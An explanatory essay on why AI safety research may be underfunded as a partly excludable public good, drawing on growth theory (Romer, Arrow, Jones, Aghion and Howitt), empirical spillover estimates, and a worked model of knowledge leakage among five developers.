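# AI safety research as a partly excludable public good, and why too little of it may be funded

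## The claim and the terms it rests on

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent AI accidents, misuse of AI, and loss of human control over AI systems. The companies that train the most capable AI models, usually called developers, do some of it, as do universities, non-profit organisations and government institutes. Economists have long expected markets to fund too little research of any kind, because everyone can benefit from an idea once it exists, but its discoverer collects only part of its value. Several writers on AI policy now apply the same reasoning to AI safety research.

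The claim is that finding out how to make an AI system safe costs a great deal, while reusing the finding costs very little. The developer that made the discovery gets some of the benefit, perhaps a more reliable product or fewer lawsuits. Rival developers get some of it free, and so does the public, which bears much of the harm when a system fails. A developer that weighs only its own costs and gains will therefore stop spending while another dollar would still bring society more than a dollar of benefit, which economists call underprovision.

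Writers differ in how strong a claim they make. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) states that safety research is a public good, so developers face a coordination problem in supplying it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, write more cautiously that markets "may" under-provide safety, since a company pays the whole cost of its safety measures but cannot capture the whole benefit. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that much safety work consists of small improvements to established techniques. He suspects undersupply only in exploratory research, where the upfront cost is high and the results spread easily, but he bases this on theory and does not measure the shortfall.

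### Rivalry, excludability and the four kinds of good

The terms come from public finance, and the economist Paul Romer set them out for research in two papers published in 1990. A good is rival if one party's use of it leaves less for others, and non-rival if any number of parties can use it at once. *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?* (Romer 1990) takes its illustrations from newspaper reports of industrial theft. Two former employees of Du Pont had threatened to reveal how the company made Lycra, and had asked for $10 million. Du Pont could have gone on using its process even if others had learned it. General Electric may have spent millions of dollars on the engineering behind the first drawing of a turbine blade, but a photocopier can make a second drawing for almost nothing.

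Excludability is how far the owner of a good can keep others from using it without permission or payment. Rivalry is a property of the good itself, but excludability depends on both technology and law, as Romer (1990) explains in *Endogenous Technological Change*. Without copyright or copy protection, anyone could copy a computer program. A parking space at a shopping centre is rival, but policing it would cost more than the space is worth, so in practice anyone can use it.

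Crossing the two properties gives four kinds of good. Most of the examples below come from Romer's papers and from Blomquist and colleagues.

| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a car | Common good: fish in the open ocean, a parking space at a shopping centre |
| **Non-rival** | Club good: copy-protected software, an uncrowded swimming pool | Public good: basic physics, a stable climate |

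Rivalry and excludability are both matters of degree, and they can change. A swimming pool is non-rival only until it gets crowded. A good can become excludable when someone invents a way to keep people from using it, as television did when broadcasters learned to scramble a signal that anyone with an aerial could once watch. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2022) attributes this view to the political economists Elinor and Vincent Ostrom. On their account, whether a good is excludable depends on the technology and institutions of the day.

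Non-excludable goods are vulnerable to free-riding, which means benefiting from a good while leaving others to pay for it. If enough parties free-ride, nobody pays and the good is never produced, even if all of them would have wanted it.

### Partial excludability: the case of statins

Most commercial research falls between a club good and a public good. A patent stops other firms from making and selling an invention, but not from reading the patent application and learning from it. Romer calls such knowledge partially excludable, meaning that its owner can control only some uses of it.

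Statins, which lower cholesterol, are a practical example of this. The Japanese biochemist Akira Endo guessed that some fungus might produce a chemical that blocks HMG-CoA reductase, an enzyme the body needs to make cholesterol. He tested 6,000 fungal broths before he found one in August 1973, according to Clinical Correlations' *On the History of Statins* (2019). The chemical, compactin, came from a mould on rice from a vendor in Kyoto. Endo (2008) writes that its structure resembled a substance the enzyme normally produces, which suggested how it blocked the enzyme.

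The American company Merck had entered the field by 1976. It successfully repeated the experiments of Endo and his colleague Kuroda (Gilson 2000, *Origin of drugs in current use*), then isolated a similar and slightly stronger molecule, lovastatin, from a different fungus. A patent on compactin could have kept Merck from selling it, but not from knowing that the enzyme was a good target and that fungi make molecules that block it.

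Published knowledge let Merck skip part of the search, but the company still faced nearly a decade of trials and paperwork. It isolated lovastatin in 1978 and won approval from the US Food and Drug Administration only in 1987. So the original discoverer has some protection even when the science is public. Romer observes that profit-seeking firms would not set out to produce such knowledge if they could keep none of it to themselves. If safety research is partly excludable, we would expect firms to do some of it, though possibly less than society would want.

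### What safety research produces

Blomquist and colleagues define AI safety as the measures and mechanisms meant to prevent accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences of AI systems. Safety research is usually contrasted with capabilities research, which is meant to enable the systems to do more. Many projects do both, so how they are labeled depends partly on what the researchers intended.

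Some AI safety researchers work on mechanistic interpretability, trying to work out which internal parts of a model produce which behaviour. Others design tests for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out long tasks without human help. In AI control, researchers assume that a model may be untrustworthy and look for ways to get useful work from it anyway. Trout stresses that these fields are young, and reckons that even interpretability began in earnest only about five years before he wrote. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is an older and more settled technique, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer.

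Several kinds of institution do this research, partly because they have different strengths. Developers have the newest models and the most computing power. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a review of the companies' publications and incentives, suggests that academia may be particularly well suited to mechanistic interpretability. Redwood Research, a non-profit, did much of the early work on AI control, and the UK government's AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous abilities.

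AI safety research produces safety knowledge, which includes findings, methods, tests, tools and sometimes data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of records of human preferences, which developers use to make a model less harmful. These records are often extremely expensive to collect, and a second developer can train on them without using them up.

### Weights and training methods

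Two further terms describe what developers most often keep secret. A modern AI model is essentially a very long calculation. It takes in text represented as numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers over many steps, and produces numbers that stand for likely next words. The multipliers are the model weights, and a large model has billions of them. During training, a computer runs the model on a huge body of text and adjusts each weight slightly to improve the predictions. Anyone who has the finished file of weights can run the model or alter it by training it further.

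Training methods are the data, algorithms and procedures a developer uses to produce the weights, including how it scores answers and the order in which it runs the stages of training. Someone could have the weights and know little about these methods.

Weights and training methods are both non-rival, like Du Pont's process for Lycra. They are also fairly easy to withhold, because a company can sell a model's answers over the internet while keeping the weights on its own servers. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but they may still keep the training methods private. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* proposes a way for an outside auditor to check which data a developer used, but the auditor would need copies of the weights from successive points in training and a record of the data used in between. According to the paper, commercial concerns may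 make developers hesitant to hand these over.

### Three meanings of "AI safety"

Writers who call AI safety a public good do not all mean the same thing. Suppose a developer finds a way to train a chatbot so that it refuses to help build a biological weapon, however cleverly a user words the request.

The method itself, written down, is *safety knowledge*. Any developer who learns it can apply it to other models.

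A chatbot trained in this way is a *safe product*, or at least a safer one. The developer can deny access to anyone who does not pay. Customers will also reward the developer directly for some kinds of safety. Trout points out that a firm that stopped its models from "hallucinating", or presenting made-up claims as fact, would gain a large advantage over its competitors.

If fewer people succeed in building such weapons as a result, the world is at lower risk. Nobody can sell that benefit by subscription, since it reaches even people who have never used a chatbot. It also depends on what every other developer does, because one company's precautions lower the risk very little if a would-be attacker can turn to a less careful developer.

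When *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* calls safety a public good, it means the safe operation of AI systems, which any number of people can benefit from without paying. The public good in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* is research. Blomquist and colleagues list safe systems, shared safety expertise and beneficial AI applications as separate framings, but they refer to "AI safety" as a whole when explaining why markets fall short. The difference matters because evidence about one meaning can be mistaken for evidence about another. Lower risk for the world may be a pure public good even if one company keeps the method that produced it private. Similarly, heavy spending on making products reliable is weak evidence that anyone is producing knowledge others can use.

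### The argument in numbered steps

With safety knowledge as its subject, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Safety knowledge is non-rival: one developer's use of a method or a test leaves no less of it for others.
2. Its producer cannot exclude others from enough of it. Methods spread through publications, through staff who change jobs and through imitation.
3. Much of the benefit falls on people who do not pay for the research.
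4. Therefore the supply of safety knowledge is too low.

The people in the third premise fall into two groups. Some are rival developers, who use a finding without paying to produce it, which economists call a knowledge spillover. The others are members of the public, who suffer less harm. Damage to people who are neither the developer nor its customers is a harm externality, and *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that safer products likewise benefit people who never bought them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that because many potential harms fall on third parties, companies may have too little reason to invest in research that would reduce them. Its example is a system that lets users create intimate images of people without their consent, where the developer does not pay for the harm to the victims. A developer may also fail to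 collect from its own customers. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models an AI supply chain in which the company that provides the underlying language model may invest too little because other firms do not fully compensate it for the value its safety work creates.

An invented example shows why it helps to distinguish the benefits to rival developers from the benefits to the public. Suppose there are five developers and a safety method that costs $10 million to find. Once it is found, all five can use it freely, and it is worth $4 million to each of them and $30 million to the public. No developer will spend $10 million to gain $4 million. If all five split the cost, each would pay $2 million and come out $2 million ahead. But each can see that if it stays out while the other four pay $2.5 million apiece, it gets the $4 million benefit without paying.

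If the method cost $30 million instead, even developers who trusted one another completely would refuse to fund it, because it is worth only $20 million to all of them together. Society would still get benefits worth $50 million for the $30 million. A research consortium could solve the problem when the cost is $10 million, but at $30 million the method needs public money or a law that makes developers pay for the harm they cause. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* makes a related point in favour of liability, which is that only the developers would then have to coordinate, instead of countless potential victims.

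The conclusion does not follow automatically. If one of the five in the same example valued the method at $12 million, it would pay the $10 million by itself and the others would benefit for free. The economist Mancur Olson used the term "privileged group" for parties with enough at stake to supply a public good regardless of what others do. Blomquist and colleagues apply the term to AI safety and suggest that powerful states might play this role. Governments and philanthropists may also pay for research that no developer would fund. The argument that funding is too low therefore assumes that such funders, taken together, do not already fill the gap.

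## Why growth theory expects too little research

Most economic work on the underfunding of research starts from two papers, one by Richard Nelson and one by Kenneth Arrow. Both economists concluded that a competitive market would spend too little on research.

### Nelson and Arrow on invention

Nelson's *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) compares the value of research to society with its value to whoever pays for it. The two values are closest in applied research, where a firm knows what product it wants and can often patent the result. Basic research has looser goals, and its results are often useful somewhere unexpected. Nelson's example is Louis Pasteur, who was studying chicken cholera when he accidentally gave some birds a weak strain. They fell ill but recovered, and they stayed healthy when he later gave them a fresh culture that should have killed them, so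 he began investigating why.

A firm that paid for such work could not know in advance which industry would gain from it. Nelson thought that firms with many products had a better chance of using the results. A firm in a competitive industry would tend to avoid research that did not lead quickly to a patent, because it would have to keep the findings secret or lose its advantage. Such secrecy is wasteful because letting one more person use a finding costs almost nothing.

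Nelson also gave a simple argument that society spends too little on basic research. Suppose that public and private laboratories do the same kind of work at the same cost. A firm expands its laboratory until the last dollar of research earns the firm just a dollar. If anyone else benefits, that last dollar brings society more than a dollar. So if private firms do any basic research at all, that suggests more of it would be worthwhile. Nelson admitted that the argument was not conclusive, because public and private laboratories do not do the same kind of work.

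Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons for underinvestment, one of which is risk. Nobody can predict what research will find, and firms cannot easily insure against failure, because an inventor who gets paid either way has less reason to work for success. A large company can spread the risk over many small projects, but Arrow considered this an imperfect solution.

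Another reason is that inventors cannot charge everyone who benefits. Using information tends to reveal it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Arrow imagines that someone runs elaborate tests and discovers that a certain metal resists high heat. The law could perhaps make people pay to use the metal for that purpose. But another inventor who hears of the result may use it to choose chemically related metals to test. Charging him, and then everyone who benefits from what he finds, would take a patent system too complicated to enforce. Selling the information directly is also hard, because a buyer cannot judge its value until he has it, and by then he has no need to pay.

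The last reason is that a firm pays for information once, however much it uses it. Information that already exists should therefore ideally be free, apart from the cost of passing it on, but then nobody has a commercial reason to produce it. Firms that manage to charge for their information can profit from research, but fewer people use the results than should. Arrow expected these problems to be worst for basic research, whose output is useful mainly for doing other research.

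Arrow found that, even with perfect patents, the reward for an invention could be less than its value to society, and that a monopolist had less to gain from inventing than an outsider. Suppose a product costs $10 to make, and buyers want 20 million units a year, less one million for every dollar of the price. In a competitive industry, the price is $10 and buyers take 10 million units. An outside inventor who cuts the cost to $6 can charge manufacturers a royalty of $4 a unit and earn $40 million a year. A monopolist making the product charges $15 at the old cost and earns $25 million. At the new cost it charges $13 and earns $49 million, so the invention is worth only $24 million to it. Society would gain $48 million if the product sold at its new cost of $6. If the invention cost $30 million a year to develop, an outsider would therefore develop it but a monopolist would not. At $45 million,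 neither would develop it, though it would still be worth the cost to society.

Arrow concluded that governments or other bodies not run for profit would have to finance some research. He thought it would be hard to decide how much. The best one could probably do, in his view, was estimate the return on past research and spend more if it was higher than the return on other investments.

Nelson (2006) changed his mind about parts of this in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*. He had assumed that nobody could patent a law of nature or a natural substance, but courts have drawn the line less sharply. Nearly a century before that paper, an American court allowed a patent on purified adrenaline because adrenaline is never pure in the body. Nelson still thought that such patents slow progress when researchers need the patented material for their own work. He had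 also come to dislike explaining universities as a response to market failure, because he thought market failure does not explain why universities do basic research or how well they do it.

### Romer: why someone has to charge more than cost

Nelson and Arrow analysed particular kinds of research and invention. In the 1990 paper that defined partial excludability for growth theory, Romer asked what happens when a whole economy grows by producing ideas. He started from the premises that better instructions for combining raw materials drive growth, that people produce many of those instructions because they expect to earn money from them, and that the instructions are non-rival.

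The last premise leads to what economists call increasing returns. Let X stand for the rival inputs to production, such as factories and workers, and A for the non-rival ones, such as designs. A company that makes disk drives can double its output by building a second factory and hiring a second workforce. It does not need a second design. In symbols:

F(A, 2X) = 2 × F(A, X)

If the company also doubles the engineering hours that go into the design, it gets a better drive. In Romer's example, 10,000 hours produce a drive that holds 20 megabytes, and 20,000 hours produce one that holds 30. With twice the factories and workers, the company makes twice as many of these better drives, so doubling every input triples the total storage it produces.

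This is a problem for the textbook model of perfect competition, in which firms take prices as given and each input earns its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of it. Because doubling X alone exactly doubles output, paying factories and workers their marginal products uses up all the revenue and leaves nothing for the design. If disk drives sold for what it costs to make one more drive, the revenue would cover the wages and the interest on the factory, but not the pay of the engineers who designed the drive. A firm that pays for research therefore has to sell above marginal cost, which requires some market power.

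Earlier growth theorists had avoided the problem. In his 1956 model, Robert Solow treated technology as something that arrives from outside the economy. Karl Shell assumed that the government provided it, and Arrow, in another 1962 paper, treated it as a side effect of building machines. Romer objected that none of these approaches allowed for firms that do research on purpose.

### The model step by step

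Romer's economy has a fixed stock of skilled labour, H, which is divided between research and manufacturing. Researchers produce designs for new kinds of machine according to this equation:

new designs per year = δ × H_A × A

Here A is the number of designs that already exist, H_A is the amount of skilled labour in research, and δ measures how productive researchers are. If the number of designs doubles, every researcher becomes twice as productive. Romer's justification is that an engineer today can draw on a hundred years of solved problems that an equally educated engineer a century ago could not.

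A firm that wants to make a new machine first has to buy the design, which comes with a patent that never expires. As the only seller, it charges more than the machine costs to make. Many firms bid for each design, which pushes its price up to the present value of all the profit the patent will bring. If that profit is π a year and the interest rate is r, a design sells for π/r.

A patent does not stop anyone from studying a design, so researchers pay nothing to use A, the stock of existing designs. Each researcher produces δA designs a year and earns that number multiplied by the price of a design. Skilled people move between research and manufacturing until both pay the same, which determines how much research the economy does.

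Romer gives two reasons why too little research gets done. The first is that each new design makes all later researchers more productive, but they do not pay for it, so its price includes none of that benefit. The second, which he considers equally important, is monopoly pricing. A patent owner cannot charge each buyer what a machine built from the design is worth to that buyer. It charges everyone the same high price and sells fewer machines than would be best, so its profit is smaller than the design's benefit to production.

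Two formulas show the size of the gap. If the economy grows at a steady rate, the market produces growth of

g = (δH − Λρ) / (σΛ + 1)

while the best possible growth rate is

g\* = (δH − Bρ) / (σB + 1 − B)

In both formulas, ρ is how heavily people discount the future and σ is how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. B is the share of manufacturing wages that goes to skilled labour. Λ is B multiplied by the monopoly markup, which is the price of a machine divided by its marginal cost. The formulas differ in two places. Replacing Λ with B removes the effect of the markup, and replacing 1 with 1 − B accounts for how each design helps later researchers.

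Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that skilled labour, ordinary labour and machines each receive a third of manufacturing output. B is then one half, the markup is 3 and Λ is 1.5. Let δH be 10%, ρ 2% and σ 2. The market puts 17.5% of skilled labour into research, and the economy grows by 1.75% a year. Correcting the markup alone would raise growth to 4.5%. Correcting both problems would raise it to 6%, with 60% of skilled labour in research.

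These figures depend heavily on the assumption that researchers become more productive in exact proportion to A, so they shouldn't be read as forecasts. Romer says that endless growth is more like an assumption of the model than a result. His conclusion about policy is more general. A research subsidy raises growth in the same way as an increase in δ. A subsidy for buying machines has no such effect in the model, because it raises the demand for skilled people in manufacturing as much as in research.

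### Jones: do ideas get harder to find?

Dividing Romer's research equation by A gives the growth rate of the stock of designs, δH_A, so doubling the number of researchers should double that rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the history of industrialised economies contradicts this prediction. The number of research scientists and engineers in the United States rose about fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s, but growth did not speed up.

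Charles Jones, who has more recently estimated how much it is worth spending to reduce the risks of AI, proposed a more general equation:

new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ

L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ is lower the more they reduce one another's productivity. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of ideas found in a year. If λ is 0.5, doubling it produces only 41% more ideas, perhaps because several teams are working on the same problem and only one team's work will add a new idea.

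The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is positive, old ideas make new ones easier to find, an effect often called standing on the shoulders of giants. If it is zero, past discoveries make no difference. If it is negative, new ideas are harder to find because researchers have already found the easy ones, as when people fish out a pond. Romer's equation is the case in which both exponents equal 1.

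Jones argued that φ must be less than 1. Growth can then stay steady only if the number of researchers keeps rising, to make up for the increasing effort that each further percentage of improvement takes. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, ideas grow in the long run at

g = λn / (1 − φ)

With λ at 1, φ at 0.5 and a research workforce growing by 1% a year, ideas grow by 2% a year. A permanent research subsidy speeds up growth for a while and leaves people permanently richer than they would have been, but the growth rate eventually returns to where it was because the subsidy does not change λ, φ or the long-run growth of the research workforce.

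This weakens Romer's conclusion about growth rates, but it does not mean that the market does enough research. With φ between 0 and 1, a researcher still helps later researchers without being paid for it. But if λ is below 1, each additional researcher makes the others less productive, a loss the additional researcher does not bear. If φ is negative, each discovery makes the next one harder. Either effect could mean that the market does too much research, which would weaken the case for a subsidy.

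### Research that takes profits from someone else

*Funding a Revolution* (1999), a National Academies review of government support for computing research, acknowledges several serious theoretical objections to the case for public support, but concludes that the evidence still favours the general presumption that research is underfunded. One of the most important objections is that a firm can profit from research by taking customers from another firm.

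In Romer's model, no invention ever makes an older one obsolete. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt modeled the opposite case in *A Model of Growth through Creative Destruction* (1992). In their economy, firms compete to improve the same product. Whoever finds the next improvement becomes the monopolist and earns all the profit, until another firm finds a better version and takes that profit away. Economists call this business stealing, though it is legal.

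A simple version of the model has N skilled workers, of whom n do research and the rest make the product. Each researcher finds an improvement at an average rate of μ per year, and each improvement multiplies productivity by γ. Output is productivity multiplied by (N − n)^a, where a lies between 0 and 1, and r is the interest rate. The market settles on the n that satisfies

1 = μ × γ × [(1 − a)/a] × (N − n) / (r + μn)

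and the best n satisfies

1 = μ × (γ − 1) × [1/a] × (N − n) / (r − μ(γ − 1)n)

The right-hand side of each equation is the value of one more researcher relative to what he could have earned making the product. The denominator in the market equation is r + μn, because a monopolist expects to lose its position to the next innovator. The denominator in the social equation is smaller, because the improvement survives and every later one builds on it. The market equation also has (1 − a)/a where the social equation has 1/a, because the monopolist cannot collect the whole value of the product. Both differences lead to too little research.

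The remaining difference pushes toward too much research. The formula for the private return to an innovation has a factor of γ where the formula for the social return has γ − 1. If an improvement makes the product 6% better (γ = 1.06), society gains only that 6%, but the innovator takes over the whole market, including the profit the previous monopolist was already making.

Which effect is stronger depends partly on how much each improvement raises productivity. Suppose that a is one half, the interest rate is 5%, and the economy would find an improvement every two years if every skilled worker did research. When each improvement raises productivity by 8%, the market puts 47% of skilled workers into research, and the best share is 75%. When each raises productivity by only 6%, the market still puts 47% into research, but the best share falls to 33%. So competition to make slightly better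 versions of a product can attract too many researchers, even though their work helps later researchers for free.

Theory alone cannot show whether an economy does too much research or too little. Charles Jones and John Williams tried to answer the question in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (1998) by connecting growth models with statistical studies of productivity. They imagined that society does a little more research this year and a little less next year, leaving the later stock of ideas unchanged. The return includes the extra output in between and the savings on next year's research. Most productivity studies measure only the extra output, so Jones and Williams argued that these studies probably underestimate the return.

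They then took 30% a year as a cautious estimate of what research returns to society. They calculated that if other investments return 7% to 14%, the best level of research spending is at least two to four times the actual level. In a later paper, *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2000), they combined duplication, business stealing, benefits that innovators don't capture, and help to later researchers in one model and tried a range of plausible values. In this model, the market usually did too little research, and it did too much mainly when duplication was severe.

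### Measuring the gap

Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen found a way to separate helpful spillovers from business stealing in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013). They relied on the fact that companies with similar technology do not always sell similar products. For example, IBM, Apple and Intel all worked on related technology, but only IBM and Apple competed for buyers of personal computers. If Apple's research helps Intel, that is probably a knowledge spillover, but if it hurts IBM, that may be because IBM is losing customers to Apple.

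The paper measured how close companies were in technology by the kinds of patents they held, and how close they were in the market by the industries they sold in. Its data covered American companies between 1981 and 2001. A company might spend more on research because its whole field has become promising, which would make its neighbours do well too. To separate the effect of the research from the effect of a promising field, the paper used changes in federal and state tax credits, which made research cheaper for some companies than for others.

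Research by companies working on similar technologies raised a company's productivity, and research by its competitors lowered its market value. The benefit was much larger than the harm. An extra dollar of research returned about 21% a year to the company that spent it and about 55% to society. The 21% includes profits taken from competitors, which the 55% leaves out.

Brian Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen extended the data to 2015 in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (2019). They estimated a private return of about 14% and a social return of about 58%, and found that spillovers were about as large as in the mid-1980s. Both studies cover only publicly listed companies, so they leave out most start-ups and all university research. They also count only part of what consumers gain when a product gets better or cheaper.

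Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers took a simpler approach in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020). They asked what would happen if an economy stopped all research for one year. It would save that year's research budget, but income would be lower by one year's growth for ever after. American income per person grows by about 1.8% a year, and research costs about 2.7% of national income. With a discount rate of 5%, the benefit of a dollar of research is

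(0.018 / 0.05) / 0.027 ≈ $13

This method does not need to track who copies whom, because the total already includes business stealing and spillovers, but it attributes all growth to research. Jones and Summers therefore allowed for delays before ideas come into use, the cost of new equipment, and improvements that people make without formal research. They still found it hard to get the return below $4 for each dollar spent. Counting better health and benefits to other countries raised it above $20. But these figures are averages over all research, and the next dollar could return much less.

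In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American businesses outside farming kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. They captured about 7% at first, and competition then reduced that share by about 20% a year. Consumers got nearly all the rest, mostly through lower prices.

*R&D is a Huge Externality, So Why Do Markets Do So Much of it?* points out that private research spending, at $463 billion a year, is more than three times public spending, at $138 billion. That is surprising if companies keep only 2% of the benefit. Part of the explanation is that Nordhaus counted only profits above a normal return on investment. A company can earn back what its research cost, plus a reasonable return, and still have almost nothing left over. The share of the benefit that a company compares with its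 costs when deciding whether to do research is therefore closer to the 14% to 21% found in the company studies than to Nordhaus's 2.2%.

A newer paper, *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023) by Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens, estimates returns of 150% to 300% on US government research outside defence. Fieldhouse and Mertens picked out large changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies since the Second World War, keeping those that did not seem to be responses to the state of the economy. They then followed business productivity for years after each change. They did not find comparable gains from defence research.

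That last result is a reason for caution in applying any of these figures to AI safety. Governments fund defence research mainly for purposes other than business productivity, so productivity studies miss most of its benefits. They also miss most of the benefits of research that prevents accidents, because output carries on as before when a safety method prevents a disaster. Nor do these studies subtract the harm that a new technology might do in future. They are good evidence that ordinary commercial research is underfunded, but they do not measure the return on AI safety research, which could be higher or lower.

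### More research, but of which kind?

The models so far treat research as one activity, of which there can be too much or too little. Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) analyzes how firms choose which technologies to work on. In his model, firms prefer to improve technologies that many people will use, because they can sell more, and technologies that help produce scarce and expensive goods, because they can charge more. Neither incentive reflects benefits or harms that nobody pays for.

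Acemoglu, Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous applied this to pollution in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012). In their model, researchers can improve either clean or dirty technology, and each kind of research builds on earlier work of the same kind. If dirty technology starts out ahead, improving it is more profitable, so researchers keep improving it and the gap grows. The best policy in the model combines a tax on pollution with a subsidy specifically for clean research. The tax makes firms take account of the damage they do today, and the subsidy rewards researchers for the help their clean research gives to later clean research.

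AI developers also choose between kinds of research. Suppose a capabilities project and a safety project cost $10 million each. The capabilities project would earn the developer $8 million. The safety project would earn it $5 million and save the public $40 million. Without a subsidy, the developer does neither. If the government pays a quarter of the cost of all research, each project costs the developer $7.5 million, so it does the capabilities project but not the safety project. If the government instead paid just over half the cost of safety research alone, the developer would do the safety project.

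The example assumes that the two kinds of research are separate, although many projects do both. Acemoglu's model also suggests that progress in capabilities could help safety. If customers will not use a more powerful system until it is reliable, progress in capabilities raises what they will pay for reliability, and developers will do more research on it. But this works only for problems that customers care about and can recognise, so it does much less about harm to strangers.

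A general subsidy could even reduce the amount of safety research for a time, because training new researchers takes years. Austan Goolsbee found in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) that much of the increase in American research spending went to higher pay for scientists and engineers who were already working. He estimated that studies that ignored this had overstated the effect of research policy by 30% to 50%. If capabilities and safety teams hire from the same small group of specialists, a subsidy that makes more capabilities projects profitable also raises the salaries that universities and non-profits have to match.

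## How leakage of knowledge changes what a developer spends

In Romer's model, researchers learn from every existing design for free. AI developers, however, can keep part of what they discover to themselves, and how much they keep affects how much research they do. A small model illustrates how, using numbers chosen for easy arithmetic rather than estimates of what real companies spend.

### Five developers and a leak

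Suppose that N developers each spend x dollars a year on safety research. The leakage rate, θ, is the fraction of one developer's results that the others can use free of charge. At θ = 0 every developer keeps everything secret, and at θ = 1 everyone can use everything. The research each developer can use, K, is what it paid for plus what leaked from the others:

K = own x + θ × the others' x

The economist Michael Spence added up research the same way in *Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance* (1984), a paper about firms that do research to lower their production costs.

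A developer that can use K dollars of research gains b × ln K from it, where b is a fixed sum of money and ln is the natural logarithm. Research therefore has diminishing returns, since every doubling of K is worth the same amount and one more dollar of K is worth b/K. The public also gains e dollars for each dollar a developer gains, because safer systems do less harm.

If N is 5, b is $100 million and e is 3, doubling K is worth $69 million to the developer and $208 million to the public.

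A developer goes on spending until one more dollar earns it just a dollar. This happens when b/K = 1, or K = b. Five identical developers reach that point when each spends

x = b / (1 + θ(N − 1))

If half of every result leaks, each developer spends $33 million. It can also use half of the $133 million that the other four spend, which brings K to $100 million. If nothing leaks, each developer has to spend the full $100 million itself to reach the same K.

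So secrecy triples the five companies' combined spending, from $167 million to $500 million, but no developer ends up knowing any more. The extra $333 million goes to rediscovering what rivals already know. Anyone who judged the state of safety research by the companies' budgets would wrongly conclude that secrecy had helped.

Spence noted that leakage weakens a firm's reason to do research but also lets an industry reach any given level of knowledge more cheaply. Giving all five developers a K of $400 million would cost $2 billion with no leakage, $667 million with θ at 0.5, and $400 million if everything leaked.

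### The Samuelson condition

Suppose again that θ is 0.5 and that each developer has stopped at $33 million. If one of them spent another dollar, it would gain $1. Half of the result would leak to each of its four rivals, who would gain 50 cents each, or $2 together. The public would gain $3 for every dollar the five developers gained, or $9 in total. The extra dollar would be worth $12 to society, but the developer counts only its own $1 gain.

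Paul Samuelson gave the general rule for this kind of problem in 1954, according to *Fifty Years after Samuelson's “The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure”* (2009). A public good should be produced until the value of one more unit, added up across everyone who benefits, falls to the cost of that unit. The values are added because a public good is non-rival, meaning many people can benefit from the same unit.

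The University of Pisa's *Samuelsons rule for public goods* (2017) derives the rule for two people by making one as well off as possible without making the other worse off. Under the rule, the sum of their marginal rates of substitution must equal the marginal rate of transformation. A person's marginal rate of substitution is how much of other goods they would give up for a little more of the public good. The marginal rate of transformation is how much of those goods the economy must give up to produce that extra amount.

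In the model, rivals can use only part of each result, so their gains count at the rate θ. Setting the total value of the last dollar equal to one dollar gives the best level of spending:

x = b(1 + e)

That is $400 million for each developer, whatever the leakage rate. A higher leakage rate makes each dollar useful to more developers, but it also gives every developer more research to draw on, so the next dollar adds less. With a logarithm, these effects cancel exactly.

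Dividing the best level by the actual level gives the shortfall factor:

(1 + e) × (1 + θ(N − 1))

The factor is 12 when half of each result leaks and 4 when nothing does, because further spending would achieve more with leakage. Moving from the market's level of spending to the best one would bring society a net gain of about $3.1 billion with leakage and about $1.3 billion without it. Leakage does not make society worse off, since the developers know the same amount either way and pay $333 million less for it when results leak.

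The factor also depends heavily on how fast the returns to research diminish. Suppose the value of one more dollar of K fell with the square of K, so that doubling K cut it to a quarter instead of a half. If the developers still stopped at $100 million, the last dollar would still be worth $12 to society, but the best level of spending would be only about 3.5 times the actual level. A high return on the next dollar therefore does not show how much more is worth spending.

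If a government pays for the research, the best level of spending also depends on the cost of raising taxes. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, points out that the simple rule holds only if taxes do not distort what people do. For example, if raising a dollar in tax cost the economy $1.30, the best level of spending per developer in the model would fall from $400 million to $308 million.

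### Two failures, multiplied together

The shortfall factor is the product of two terms: 1 + e, for the harm externality, and 1 + θ(N − 1), for the knowledge spillover. The harm externality alone makes the best level of spending four times the actual level, and the spillover triples that ratio when θ is 0.5. By comparison, in the company studies of ordinary commercial research, the estimated return to society is 2.6 to 4 times the return to the firm.

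The two failures multiply each other because rivals' systems can harm the public too. When a developer spends one more dollar on research, the public gains $9, of which $3 comes from safer systems at that developer and $6 from safer systems at its rivals.

The same combination affects technology for reducing pollution. Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2004) concluded in *A Tale of Two Market Failures* that markets "doubly" underprovide it, and that environmental policy alone probably does not give firms enough reason to develop it.

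In the model, each developer spends the best amount, $400 million, only if it counts both the public's gain and its rivals' gains. If developers had to pay for all the harm their systems did, they would count the public's gain as their own. K would rise to $400 million, but each developer would spend only $133 million, a third of the best level, because it would still ignore what its rivals learned. If the developers instead agreed to count one another's gains but not the public's, each would spend $100 million, a quarter of the best level.

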